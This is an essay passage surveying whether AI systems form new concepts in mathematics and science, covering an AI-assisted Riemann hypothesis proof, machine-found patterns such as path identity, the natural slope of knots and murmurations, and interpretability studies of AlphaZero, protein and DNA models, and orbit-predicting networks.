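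If he is right, the proof came before the theory. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, takes a similar view. He compares Alpöge to someone who has found the right volume in a library of every possible book, and writes that "now the work on RH can begin".

### How mathematics gains new concepts

Gangloff's paper, which appeared in August, offers a way to judge what such a proof contributes. It distinguishes four ways in which mathematicians have arrived at new concepts:

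- **Reflexive** mathematics turns an existing practice into an object of study. Turing did this with calculation, and Kurt Gödel did it with proof.
- **Analogical** mathematics borrows a structure from science and uses it for something else.
- **Problem-driven** mathematics produces concepts as a by-product of solving a problem, as with Galois's groups.
- **Bridging** connects two distant areas of mathematics.

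His example of the analogical kind is entropy. In the 1950s mathematicians could not tell when two endless random sequences were the same process in a different code. Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai adapted entropy from physics to tell such processes apart. A fair coin produces 1 bit per toss and a fair four-sided die produces 2 bits per roll, so one cannot be a recoding of the other. A five-sided die that shows one face half the time, and each of the others an eighth of the time, also produces 2 bits. Donald Ornstein proved in 1970 that equal entropy is enough to make two such processes recodings of each other, so the two dice are equivalent. In 2010, almost 150 years after Clausius named entropy, Lewis Bowen extended Kolmogorov and Sinai's version to sofic groups. OpenAI's model has now found a group outside this class.

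Gangloff divides two of the four routes into an easier and a harder case. Solving a problem is easier when it needs only an example than when it needs a new theory. Connecting two areas is easier when they already share quantities that can be compared, as in a well-known machine-learning study of knots, than when someone has to invent the link. He argues that current systems can handle the easier cases by recombining known moves, but that the harder cases require a new kind of object that recombination can never produce.

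Part of his evidence was that nearly every headline result from self-directed AI systems was an example, and this is now out of date. The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about infinitely many zeros, so nobody can prove it by giving a single example. This does not refute his claim, because a general theorem need not introduce a new kind of object either.

The chain of theta lifts is the best candidate for such an object so far. It fills a gap where mathematicians had no substitute for repeated zeros, which puts it in the harder half of bridging. Even if it only combines known operations, it could still be new. A group is also made of familiar things, rearrangements that can be carried out one after another, and Gangloff accepts that every new definition uses existing pieces.

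His own test is that a real concept should be short and reused. The idea that a chain of √X lifts can stand in for a repeated zero is short enough to state in a sentence, but its only known reuse is on neighbouring problems. Even if it passes the test later, Claude would deserve only part of the credit, since Alpöge chose the analogy that led to it.

The whole proof could also be recombination. Gangloff's claim would then still hold but matter much less. In March, Tao said mathematicians were fairly sure that the Riemann hypothesis needed either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. If recombination can supply that connection, it can do much of what mathematicians thought required new theories.

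Gowers's test gives a similar result. The proof goes far beyond earlier results and has prompted a lot of work, but so far most of that work has gone into shortening and explaining the proof. After the cap-set breakthrough, by contrast, mathematicians soon applied the method to other problems.

### How the machines write mathematics

*AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) looked for differences between AI and human mathematics by comparing public accounts of AI results on 11 problems, including the unit distance conjecture, with 58 human papers on the same problems. Ding scored the texts on six features, using a separate program for each, trained on other texts of a known type. For explaining methods, for example, Ding trained the program to distinguish methods papers from announcements of results. The scores below show how far the AI texts are above or below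 the human ones, in standard deviations of the human papers on the same problem.

| Feature of the text | AI compared with human | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to resolve the problem | +1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 |
| Connects different fields | +0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 |
| Extends beyond the case in hand | −0.12 | −0.50 to 0.23 |
| States assumptions and limits | −0.72 | −1.27 to −0.19 |
| Raises further questions | −1.09 | −1.90 to −0.39 |
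| Explains its methods | −1.18 | −1.85 to −0.53 |

If the human scores follow a bell curve, a difference of −1.18 means that about 88% of the human papers explain their methods more than a typical AI text does. The intervals are wide because there are only 11 problems, but leaving out any one problem does not change the direction of any result.

The differences fit the idea that AI systems combine ideas across fields and do not build theories. However, Ding cautions that the study measures how people and systems present their work, not how they think. The programs score words, phrases and the way a text links its claims, and a text can leave out the most interesting part of the reasoning behind it. The original Riemann proof is an extreme case because only one of its roughly 175,000 files contained any comments. It would have scored very poorly on explaining methods, whatever ideas it contained.

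Li and colleagues studied how models use existing concepts and theorems by having three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* in order, using only the definitions, basic assumptions and earlier propositions. About 40% of the models' citations went to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% in the human proofs. The models tended to argue from first principles where Euclid relied on a theorem he had already proved. If models also do this in research, it would help explain why AI proofs are so long. But much of the difference may arise only because the human text often leaves obvious steps uncited. In about two thirds of its proofs, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the same logical path as the human text and differed only in how detailed its citations were.

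### The missing test

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the most careful trial of AI on research mathematics, tested four AI systems on ten problems contributed by mathematicians who had solved them but not published the solutions. It was not meant to measure theory building. About 30 experts refereed the answers and accepted a proof from at least one system on seven of the ten problems. On one problem, about equations involving randomness, a system impressed the referees with an approach that differed from the human solution. On another, three systems succeeded by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published, and several answers reused the author's terminology without citing the paper. The team used models that were public in May, so the score is weak evidence of what the systems of December can do.

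Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding the right definitions and frameworks at least as important as proving theorems. But they write that they have no concrete proposals for testing experimentally whether an AI system can produce useful ones. Unlike a proof, which is already right or wrong when a system submits it, a definition proves useful only when other people use it.

For now, judging whether the proofs introduced new ideas depends on a process Tao calls canonicalisation. Mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, replace its first proof with a better one, connect it to neighbouring results and put it into textbooks. Tao considers this the slowest and most valuable stage, and the one where AI tools can help least. The tools also depend on this process, because earlier mathematicians had already canonicalised the theories in their training data.

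## When a machine result did lead to a new concept, who formed it?

It is too early to know which ideas mathematicians will reuse from the 2026 proofs. Three older machine results, in quantum optics, knot theory and number theory, have already led to concepts that researchers named and applied to further cases. The people involved have also described how they got from the computer's output to the finished idea.

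### Entanglement by path identity

In 2014 Mario Krenn, then a doctoral student in Vienna, wanted to produce a particular state of entangled photons, particles of light that physicists can describe fully only as a group. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* recounts that Krenn and other students spent months at a blackboard without finding a suitable experiment. Krenn wrote Melvin, a program that assembles crystals, beam splitters, holograms and other parts on a virtual table and calculates the resulting state. According to *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (2015), the researchers supplied the physics and set the problem, and Melvin could add useful groups of parts to its own toolbox.

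Melvin found a design overnight, and *Experimental GHZ Entanglement beyond Qubits* (2017) reports that it worked in the laboratory. But physicists had specified the entangled state in advance, so the design was a new way to make a known kind of state. Robert Fickler, who worked on the experiment, thought the team could have found the design themselves, but conceded that they hadn't.

The new concept came from a search with a looser objective. Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger (2020), in *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments*, explain that Melvin searched for three-photon states with many different patterns of entanglement instead of one target. Every setup started with two crystals, each able to emit a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions, meaning each photon has three distinguishable states linked to its partner's. The combination seemed limited to 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. After about 50,000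 hours of processor time, Melvin had found 21 patterns, 20 within that limit and one with 10 dimensions.

The limit was based on the assumption that each crystal emits one pair. In the odd setup, both pairs could also come from the same crystal, and the paths overlapped so that these possibilities combined. This is a version of a technique that Zou, Wang and Mandel demonstrated in 1991. The team had not known about it and nobody had put it in the toolbox, but the program's rules allowed arrangements in which it could arise.

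Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues next explicitly allowed Melvin to overlap the paths from several crystals, removed parts such as beam splitters, and ran it again, as they describe in *Entanglement by Path Identity* (2016). Melvin still found highly entangled states. They then restricted it to the simplest case, in which each photon is polarised either horizontally or vertically, and understood the principle from that solution.

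Suppose an experiment has four paths, a, b, c and d, and four crystals that can each emit a pair of photons. The first crystal emits horizontal photons into a and c, and the second emits horizontal photons into b and d. The third emits vertical photons into a and b, and the fourth emits vertical photons into c and d. The experimenter counts only the cases where two pairs appear and every path has one photon. In those cases, either the first two crystals emitted the pairs, giving four horizontal photons, or the last two did, giving four vertical ones. Any other combination leaves a path empty. For example, the first and third crystals together put two photons in a and none in d. Because the paths from different crystals coincide, there is no record of which two emitted the photons. The photons are therefore in a combination of "all horizontal" and "all vertical", which is an entangled state,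 even though no single crystal emits entangled photons.

Path identity groups cases that had seemed separate, and a common two-crystal source of entangled photon pairs turned out to be its simplest example. Path identity also led to a new way of reasoning about experiments. *Krenn-Gu conjecture for sparse graphs* (2024) recounts how Krenn, Gu and Zeilinger found in 2017 that they could draw large classes of optical experiments as graphs. In the example above, each path becomes a point and each crystal becomes a line between two points. A photon in every path corresponds to a set of lines that touches each point exactly once.

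The 2016 paper also proposed a setup for six photons entangled in five dimensions, and the graph shows a problem with it. The setup uses five such sets of three lines, which together connect every pair of the six points. But six fully connected points have 15 such sets, so ten unwanted combinations also put a photon in every path. Krenn and Gu conjectured that, for states of this kind, no choice of crystal strengths can make the unwanted combinations cancel out. In November 2026, *A Tensor-Algebraic No-Go Theorem for High-Dimensional Photonic Greenberger–Horne–Zeilinger States* presented a related impossibility theorem that its authors discovered with help from the AI system AlphaProof Nexus.

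Experimenters use path identity too. *Quantum interference between distant creation processes* (2023) cites a version on a chip and a long review article on the subject. *Entangling independent particles by path identity* (2024) extends the method to particles from independent sources. Path identity is therefore a clear case of a machine result leading to a reusable concept, although part of the idea dates from 1991.

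### The natural slope of a knot

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop of string, and many numbers describe its shape. One is the signature, a whole number that carries information about surfaces in four dimensions. Others come from hyperbolic geometry, a curved geometry that the space around many knots naturally has. Mathematicians had studied these two kinds of numbers mostly separately.

Researchers at DeepMind and two Oxford mathematicians trained a neural network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric numbers. The network was right 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, so the signature and the geometric numbers had to be related. They then calculated attribution scores, which measure how strongly each input affects the prediction. Three inputs stood out, all of which describe the surface of a tube around the knot.

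This surface is flat in the geometric sense. One could make it from a parallelogram by gluing opposite sides together. One side, the meridian μ, goes once around the string, and the other, the longitude λ, runs along its whole length. Starting on a meridian, walk along the tube at right angles to it until you come back to it. You have then gone one longitude minus some number of meridians. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, named that number the natural slope. If μ and λ are complex numbers, which record a length and a direction, the slope is the real part of their ratio:

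$$\text{slope}(K)=\operatorname{Re}(\lambda/\mu)$$

The knot listed as 12a52 has λ = 27.7228 and μ = −1.2838 + 0.5145i, which gives a slope of −18.6, and its signature is −8. The stevedore knot has a slope of 1.8 and a signature of 0. In general, the slope is close to twice the signature.

The network did not output this formula. Davies and colleagues write that machine learning showed them an unexpected curved relation between the signature and the real part of μ, and that this led them to define the slope, which turned the curve into nearly a straight line. They also had to work out when the rule fails. One might guess that the gap between the slope and twice the signature is never more than a fixed multiple of the volume of the space around the knot. They disproved this by twisting three strands of a knot more and more, and proved a corrected version:

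$$|2\sigma(K)-\text{slope}(K)|<c\,\frac{\text{vol}(K)}{\text{inj}(K)^{3}}$$

Here σ is the signature and c is a constant. The term inj is small when the space has narrow places, and a smaller inj permits a larger gap.

The slope also helped with other problems. Topologists build new spaces by cutting out the tube around a knot and gluing it back differently. The new space usually has hyperbolic geometry, and the theorem limits where the exceptions can be. The theorem also gives what seems to be the first bound from hyperbolic geometry on how complicated a surface in four dimensions must be when its edge is the knot. These uses all appear in the paper that introduced the slope, so they are weaker evidence of its value than other groups' later work is for path identity.

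He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, judges that the knot result narrowly fails the "Birch Test", a half-joking standard for AI discoveries in mathematics. The test requires a discovery to be automatic, clear enough to state as a conjecture, and hard enough for the community to work on. In He's view, the knot result fails the last condition because its discoverers could prove it themselves. That condition is reasonable for a conjecture, but a concept can be useful even if the first theorem about it is quick to prove.

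### Murmurations

An elliptic curve is an equation such as y<sup>2</sup> + y = x<sup>3</sup> − x. Number theorists want to know how many solutions it has in fractions. The number is finite if the curve's rank is 0 and infinite if the rank is higher, but nobody has a proven method for finding the rank of every curve. Solutions are much easier to count "modulo p", which means comparing only the remainders after division by a prime p. The equation above has 16 solutions modulo 11, where one would expect about 11. The difference, 11 − 16 = −5, is called a<sub>11</sub>. Each curve has one such number for every prime.

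In 2020 Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver found that simple machine-learning programs could predict the rank from these numbers. *Murmurations* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports one test in which a program distinguished rank 0 from rank 1 with 96% precision. The three researchers didn't know why the programs worked so well. Quanta Magazine's *Elliptic Curve ‘Murmurations’ Found With AI Take Flight* (2024) reports that Lee asked an undergraduate, Alexey Pozdnyakov, to find out. Pozdnyakov took thousands of curves with similar conductors (a measure of a curve's complexity), separated them by rank, and averaged a<sub>p</sub> over each group for every prime. The averages formed two waves.

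Number theorists expected curves of higher rank to have more solutions modulo primes, which would make a<sub>p</sub> negative on average. Among curves with odd rank and conductors between 200 and 400, the average is −2.3 at p = 13, but it rises to +1.5 at p = 53 and falls to −1.8 at p = 97. Curves with larger conductors show the same wave, stretched in proportion to the conductor.

Pozdnyakov was at first just happy to have finished the assignment, but Lee recognised that the pattern was surprising. Oliver thought it looked like a flock of birds, Lee looked up the word for that, "murmuration", and Yang-Hui He suggested using it in the title of their paper. They were also lucky that the database they used sorted curves by conductor, and that Pozdnyakov did not rescale the numbers as an expert would have, which left the waves large enough to see.

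The concept spread quickly. Andrew Sutherland of MIT computed over a billion curves to examine the waves and found similar ones in other families of functions. Nina Zubrilina proved an exact formula for one of those families, modular forms. Martin (2025), in *Variations on murmurations*, lists several other settings where mathematicians have found the effect and looks for variants of it. A formula for elliptic curves has been harder to prove. Cowan (2024), in *Murmurations and ratios conjectures*, derived a version that rests on unproved assumptions and orders the curves differently, but according to *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (2026), nobody has proved a full formula. The name now covers a family of related patterns, and the search for a common explanation has produced new theorems. This is good evidence that murmurations are a useful concept.

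### Which steps the machines took

| Step | Path identity | Natural slope | Murmurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the representation | People: a toolbox of optical parts | People: a list of known knot numbers | People: the numbers a<sub>p</sub> |
| Produce the clue | Machine: a state with 10 dimensions | Machine: accurate predictions and attribution scores | Machine: accurate predictions of rank |
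| Notice that something needs explaining | People | People | People |
| Isolate the pattern | Both: people simplified the problem and Melvin solved it again | Both: the scores selected three inputs and people plotted them | A person: Pozdnyakov averaged the curves |
| State the concept and extend it | People | People | People |

In each case, someone needed a prior expectation to notice the clue. The 10-dimensional state was remarkable only to someone who thought nine dimensions was the limit, and Melvin handled it like any other solution. The waves surprised Lee because of what number theorists believed about rank.

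### Programs built to form concepts themselves

Some researchers have also tried to automate the later steps, following BACON and AM, early programs that arrived at the concepts of specific heat and number without being given them. In 2020, Raban Iten and colleagues at ETH Zurich published a neural network called SciNet. One half of the network compresses observations into a few internal variables, and the other half answers questions using only those variables. In one test, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict their later directions. Its two internal variables turned out to be combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, so the network had rediscovered the variables of Copernicus's system.

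The network's designers had required its variables to change by a fixed amount at each time step. Planets move almost evenly around the Sun but quite unevenly across Earth's sky, so this requirement largely determined the choice of the Sun as the centre. The researchers also had to compare the variables with known angles to recognise what they represented.

Boyuan Chen, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University went further in 2022 by starting from raw video. Their program estimates how many variables a moving system needs, then constructs a set of them. For a double pendulum, a rod swinging from the end of another rod, it estimated 4.7, close to the correct four (two angles and two speeds). Two of its variables roughly matched the angles, but the researchers could not interpret the other two. The program also produced variables for a lava lamp and for flames, for which physicists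 have no standard short list. These may be new to science, but nobody can yet say what they mean, and the program produced different ones each time the team restarted it. They help predict the video but are not yet concepts that scientists could apply elsewhere.

AI-Newton, which researchers at Peking University presented in 2025, writes its concepts as formulas that people can read. The team gave it 46 simulated mechanics experiments, along with positions, times and a language for combining them. The program defines further quantities itself, stores them and uses them to state later laws. For example, it can define a ball's mass by how far the ball stretches a standard spring. It rediscovered Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation. This is real concept formation in the sense that AM's was, because the program could not have stated its later laws so simply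 without the quantities it had defined. Its main results were already known to physics, and the researchers had chosen experiments that Newtonian concepts were known to explain.

Aguilar and Aguirre gave their program even more of the reasoning. They studied how Einstein concluded that time is relative and turned his steps into rules, such as keeping a property while changing the concept it belongs to, and swapping an assumption with a conclusion. The program combines these rules to reach the same result. This shows that a computer can carry out such a step once somebody has described it, but not that a computer could have worked out which step to take.

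A program can generate mathematical definitions endlessly, but choosing the interesting ones is difficult. In the late 1990s, Simon Colton's program HR proposed the concept of numbers that are divisible by their number of divisors. Nine qualifies because it has three divisors (1, 3 and 9) and is divisible by 3, while 10 does not because it has four divisors. Colton named these refactorable numbers and proved several theorems about them, then learned that two mathematicians had defined the same numbers in 1990. HR had still reached a definition that Colton did not know and that other people had independently found worth studying.

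Modern programs use language models to decide what is interesting. FERMAT, a system that George Tsoukalas and colleagues presented in 2025, lets a program define concepts, make conjectures and try to prove them. A language model repeatedly rewrites the code that scores how interesting each concept is. The program found more of the known concepts of elementary number theory and finite fields with these evolved scores than with scores that people had written. Testing against known concepts is sensible because the right answers are clear, but it cannot show whether the score would be high for a valuable concept that mathematicians don't have yet, which is another example of Cao and Yang's verifier gap.

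### One author or several?

The three successful cases can be read as ones in which the machine found an anomaly and people formed the concept. In *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Moradifam (2026) describes the knot network this way, calling it an "intuition pump" that provided a correlation for mathematicians to turn into a theorem. The table mostly supports this reading, since no program in the three cases produced a statement of the general idea or applied it to a different problem.

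The other reading is that the concept is a joint product with no single author. Path identity fits this reading best. Melvin's setup used the principle before anyone understood it, and the team needed Melvin's simplified solutions to identify it. In their paper, they thanked Melvin for investigating 100 million experiments. The human credit is also shared. Path identity builds on an idea that Zhe-Yu Ou proposed before the 1991 experiment, and four people contributed different steps to murmurations.

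Machine learning also had more to do with murmurations than Pozdnyakov's averages suggest. Yang-Hui He and colleagues later applied a standard statistical method that finds the direction in which data vary most. It gave each prime a weight, and the weights formed the same wave, although they had not given the program the curves' ranks. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a 2026 study in which a network trained to predict rank picked up both murmurations and an older pattern. But He and colleagues caution that the older pattern dominates what such tools display, so a person looking only at the output could easily miss the new one. They also report that experts think somebody could have spotted murmurations in the data available in the 1950s.

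The two readings answer slightly different questions. The joint account is right about what caused the discovery, especially for path identity. But in all three cases, people turned the result into something other scientists could reuse. That step matters more for whether AI systems create concepts, because without an explanation, the 10-dimensional state would have been one more entry in Melvin's list.

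These cases are old, however, and Melvin could not read a paper or investigate why a result was strange. An AI agent of 2026 can try to investigate an odd output, simplify the problem and apply the idea elsewhere. Yang-Hui He is neutral about whether such systems will create new fields, but sees no reason they could not build up to it from the steps they have already taken.

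## Do trained networks hold concepts that people lack?

The network that predicted knot signatures probably relied on something close to the natural slope before mathematicians had defined that concept, although the network could output only a signature. Other systems with a fixed output format, such as AlphaFold, which outputs coordinates and confidence scores, might also contain useful ideas that nobody has extracted. Ideas can be hard to find even in a system's output. In November 2026, the groups that maintain Lean confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before mathematicians had a readable version.

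Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, describe human and machine concepts as overlapping sets, with some concepts held only by people and some only by machines. They suspect that AlphaGo's move 37 came from a general pattern that only the machine had. A surprising move is weak evidence for this, because a program can also find one by calculating further ahead than people can. Researchers therefore look for concepts in the activity inside the network.

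### How to read a network's activity

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activity, with one number per neuron. Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a *direction* in this activity, meaning a fixed set of weights, one per neuron. Suppose a layer of a chess program has three neurons, and the weights for "exposed king" are (1, 0, 1). If a position produces the activity (2, 0, 1), multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives 3, so the concept is present. The activity (0, 4, 0) gives 0, so the concept is absent.

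People can find such a direction by labelling examples of a concept they already have. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and had never seen a human game. Human and machine concepts therefore overlap a good deal, at least in chess. But this method can't find concepts that people lack, because it starts from human labels.

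A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a second network that splits a layer's activity into many separate "features", as Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, explain with this formula:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here x is the layer's activity, d<sub>i</sub> is the direction of feature i, f<sub>i</sub>(x) is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct x while keeping most features at zero.

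This can separate features even when they outnumber the neurons. Suppose two neurons encode three features along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three, so its activity is hard to interpret by itself. But the activity (−1, −1.74) is exactly twice the third direction, so the simplest explanation is that only the third feature is active, with a strength of 2. Researchers then collect the inputs that activate a feature and try to work out what they have in common.

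### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for chess concepts without using human labels. They took positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move, and compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with inferior ones. They then looked for a direction in the network's activations that involved few neurons and along which the preferred continuation scored higher than the inferior ones at every step. Such a direction might represent AlphaZero's reason for preferring that continuation.

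This produced many candidate concepts, some of which were familiar or applied to only one position. The researchers first tested whether each concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than a version trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

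A second filter kept a concept only if its direction was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games. It removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, so fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both.

Passing the novelty filter is only indirect evidence that people lack a concept. In one late layer, AlphaZero's activity varied in 8,269 independent directions on positions from its own games and in 7,857 on positions from human games, a difference of about 5%. The extra directions may represent new ideas, but they could also come from types of position that people rarely reach.

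Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts, without being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
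| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance exposes Black's king. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and still have the better position. If the pawn has not moved, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions and two of four afterwards, and described the idea as "useful" but "not natural".

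The experiment is good evidence that even world champions can learn something from AlphaZero's internal activity, but weaker evidence that they learned specific new concepts. Unlike the AI students, the grandmasters had no comparison group that trained on random positions, so they may simply have learned to expect counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible because they look for unusual ideas anyway.

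It is also unclear what the puzzles for a single concept have in common. Schut and colleagues say that the ideas often combine known chess concepts in unusual ways, which would make them combinational in Boden's terms. Their method does not describe a concept in words, so players can pass it on only by showing examples.

### Unlabelled features in biology

Simon and Zou applied sparse autoencoders to a small version of ESM-2, a protein language model that learned by filling in hidden amino acids. Each of its six layers has 320 neurons, which they expanded into 10,240 features. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of known protein properties, such as binding sites. Up to 2,548 features in a layer clearly matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. No features matched when they scrambled the network's weights first, so the matches reflect something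 ESM-2 had learned.

Simon and Zou also showed that some features influence the network's predictions. Collagen, the protein that strengthens skin and bone, has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three of the features follow this pattern. When they increased these features at one glycine, the network became more likely to predict another glycine three positions later.

Fewer than 20% of the features match a Swiss-Prot concept, but a feature without a label in this one database can still detect something biologists already know. For example, one unlabelled feature detects the hexapeptide beta helix, a coiled shape that biologists had already named and that is found in proteins with many different functions.

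Simon and Zou also asked Claude to describe 1,200 features, then used the descriptions to predict how strongly other proteins would activate them. The typical correlation with the true values was 0.72, and it barely depended on how well the feature matched the database. Existing vocabulary therefore covers much of what the unlabelled features detect, but this correlation accounts for only about half of the variation in activation, so the descriptions could be missing part of what the features detect.

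The features have been more clearly useful for finding new members of known categories. One feature marks the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. It responded strongly to a protein that had no Nudix box listed in Swiss-Prot, and a second database confirmed that the protein has one.

Researchers have found a similar mixture in Evo 2, a model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA (*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, 2026). *Interpreting Evo 2*, by Goodfire, a company that specialises in examining networks, reports features for a wide range of biological concepts. In *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, such features were easier to interpret than the raw activity in 42 of 55 tests. But the tests used existing annotations of the human genome, so a feature for something unknown to biologists could not have scored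 well.

Even a feature with a familiar label may not match the concept closely. One Evo 2 feature appeared to detect prophages, which are viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's genome. In *LAMBDA*, a test of prophage detection, the feature marked prophages cleanly in some genomes but gave noisy or misplaced signals in others. A detector built on the feature scored 0.636, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, while an ordinary classifier using Evo 2 scored 0.680.

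### The Alzheimer's biomarker

In a 2026 project, Goodfire and the company Prima Mente got closer to a scientific discovery. Prima Mente had built Pleiades, a model of DNA and methylation, the pattern of small chemical tags that cells attach to DNA. A classifier based on Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from loose fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the researchers investigated what information the classifier was using.

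The researchers expected the classifier to rely on methylation, which earlier studies had linked to the disease. But nine features found by a sparse autoencoder accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely followed the length of the DNA fragments. Pleiades also represented some lengths differently from others, especially those around 147 and 167 letters. About 147 letters of DNA wrap around one of the protein spools in a cell, and adding a short linking piece brings the length to about 167.

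The researchers then built a much simpler classifier that used only fragment lengths and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. It scored 0.78, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen patient as more likely to have the disease than a randomly chosen healthy person 78% of the time. A classifier that used only methylation scored 0.55, barely better than chance. The length-based result is encouraging, but its 95% interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95 and overlaps with the interval for methylation.

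Goodfire's *Life Sciences* calls the link between fragment length and Alzheimer's the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. If the link holds up, it will be a new use for a known measurement, since cancer researchers already study fragment length but people had not systematically tried it for Alzheimer's. Goodfire warns that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease.

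### Orbits without gravity

A network can predict very well and still lack the concept a scientist would use. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the next positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation.

Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, using geometric rules. Newton explained them with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

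$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

Under Newton's law of gravitation, doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force between them to a quarter, and the same law applies to falling objects and tides. Vafa and colleagues tested whether their network had made a similar step. They trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, reasoning that a network that already represented the quantities in Newton's law would learn this from a few examples.

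The model predicted forces in our solar system poorly after training on 1% of the true values. The researchers then trained it on forces from 10,000 systems and searched for a formula that fit its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19 m<sub>1</sub>)), which does not include distance. The search produced Newton's law every time for a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

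They found something similar in the board game Othello, where different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on a few labelled games. A network that represents the game as boards should give the same label to two games that end in the same position. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a network already trained on millions of Othello games scored 0.703, and one without that earlier training scored 0.708.

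When networks had to reconstruct the Othello board, they often got the pieces wrong but the set of legal moves right. They seemed to group boards by which moves were possible, which is enough to predict a legal next move. Othello players do not normally group boards this way, but the grouping does not help with other questions, such as which player has more pieces.

The Othello result also weakens the evidence from reading a network's activity. Other researchers had read the board position from the activity of Othello networks, but Vafa and colleagues point out that a network can contain this information without relying on it when it learns a new task.

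Their orbit experiment is strong evidence that this network had not formed Newton's concept, but it does not rule out every other concept. The search for formulas used only the masses and the distance, so if the network had organised orbits around some unfamiliar quantity, its answers could look like nonsense. Vafa and colleagues think the network had learned a patchwork of local rules, which fits better with the way the formula changed from sample to sample.

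The result may also depend on the type of network. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in did recover the law of gravitation. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines how a network's built-in assumptions, or *inductive biases*, affect whether it learns such a law. When people choose assumptions that make a concept easy to find, they supply part of the concept. SciNet's designers did this when they required its variables to change evenly.

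### When a feature becomes a concept

A feature that helps a network predict its training data is at least a useful statistic. To count as a concept, it would have to be useful well beyond the task it came from, as entropy was.

Suppose a feature in a trained network is active in 200 proteins that share no other known property. Researchers could first change the feature and check whether the network's predictions change. They could then test whether the feature predicts something that played no part in the training, such as which of the proteins survive heating to 80 °C, even after they account for every known property that might explain the result. Finally, biologists could study some examples and try to identify new ones. If all this worked, the feature would be a concept, even if nobody had named it yet, because it would group proteins in a way that let people predict something new.

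The chess concepts come closest to passing such a series of tests, because both a weaker program and human players used them in unfamiliar positions. But they have been useful only for choosing chess moves. Most of the unlabelled protein features have not been tested outside the model that produced them.

### Values in unfamiliar categories

Concepts that only machines have would also be a problem for AI alignment. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its *ontology*, the set of objects and states it uses to model the world. Suppose its goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are no longer basic objects, its goal may no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological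 crisis.

One solution is to translate the new ontology into the old one. Let U be the function that assigns a value to each state in the old ontology, and let φ match each new state to one or more old ones, with probabilities. The value of a new state s is then the average of U over the old states that φ matches it to:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{o}\varphi(o\mid s)\,U(o)$$

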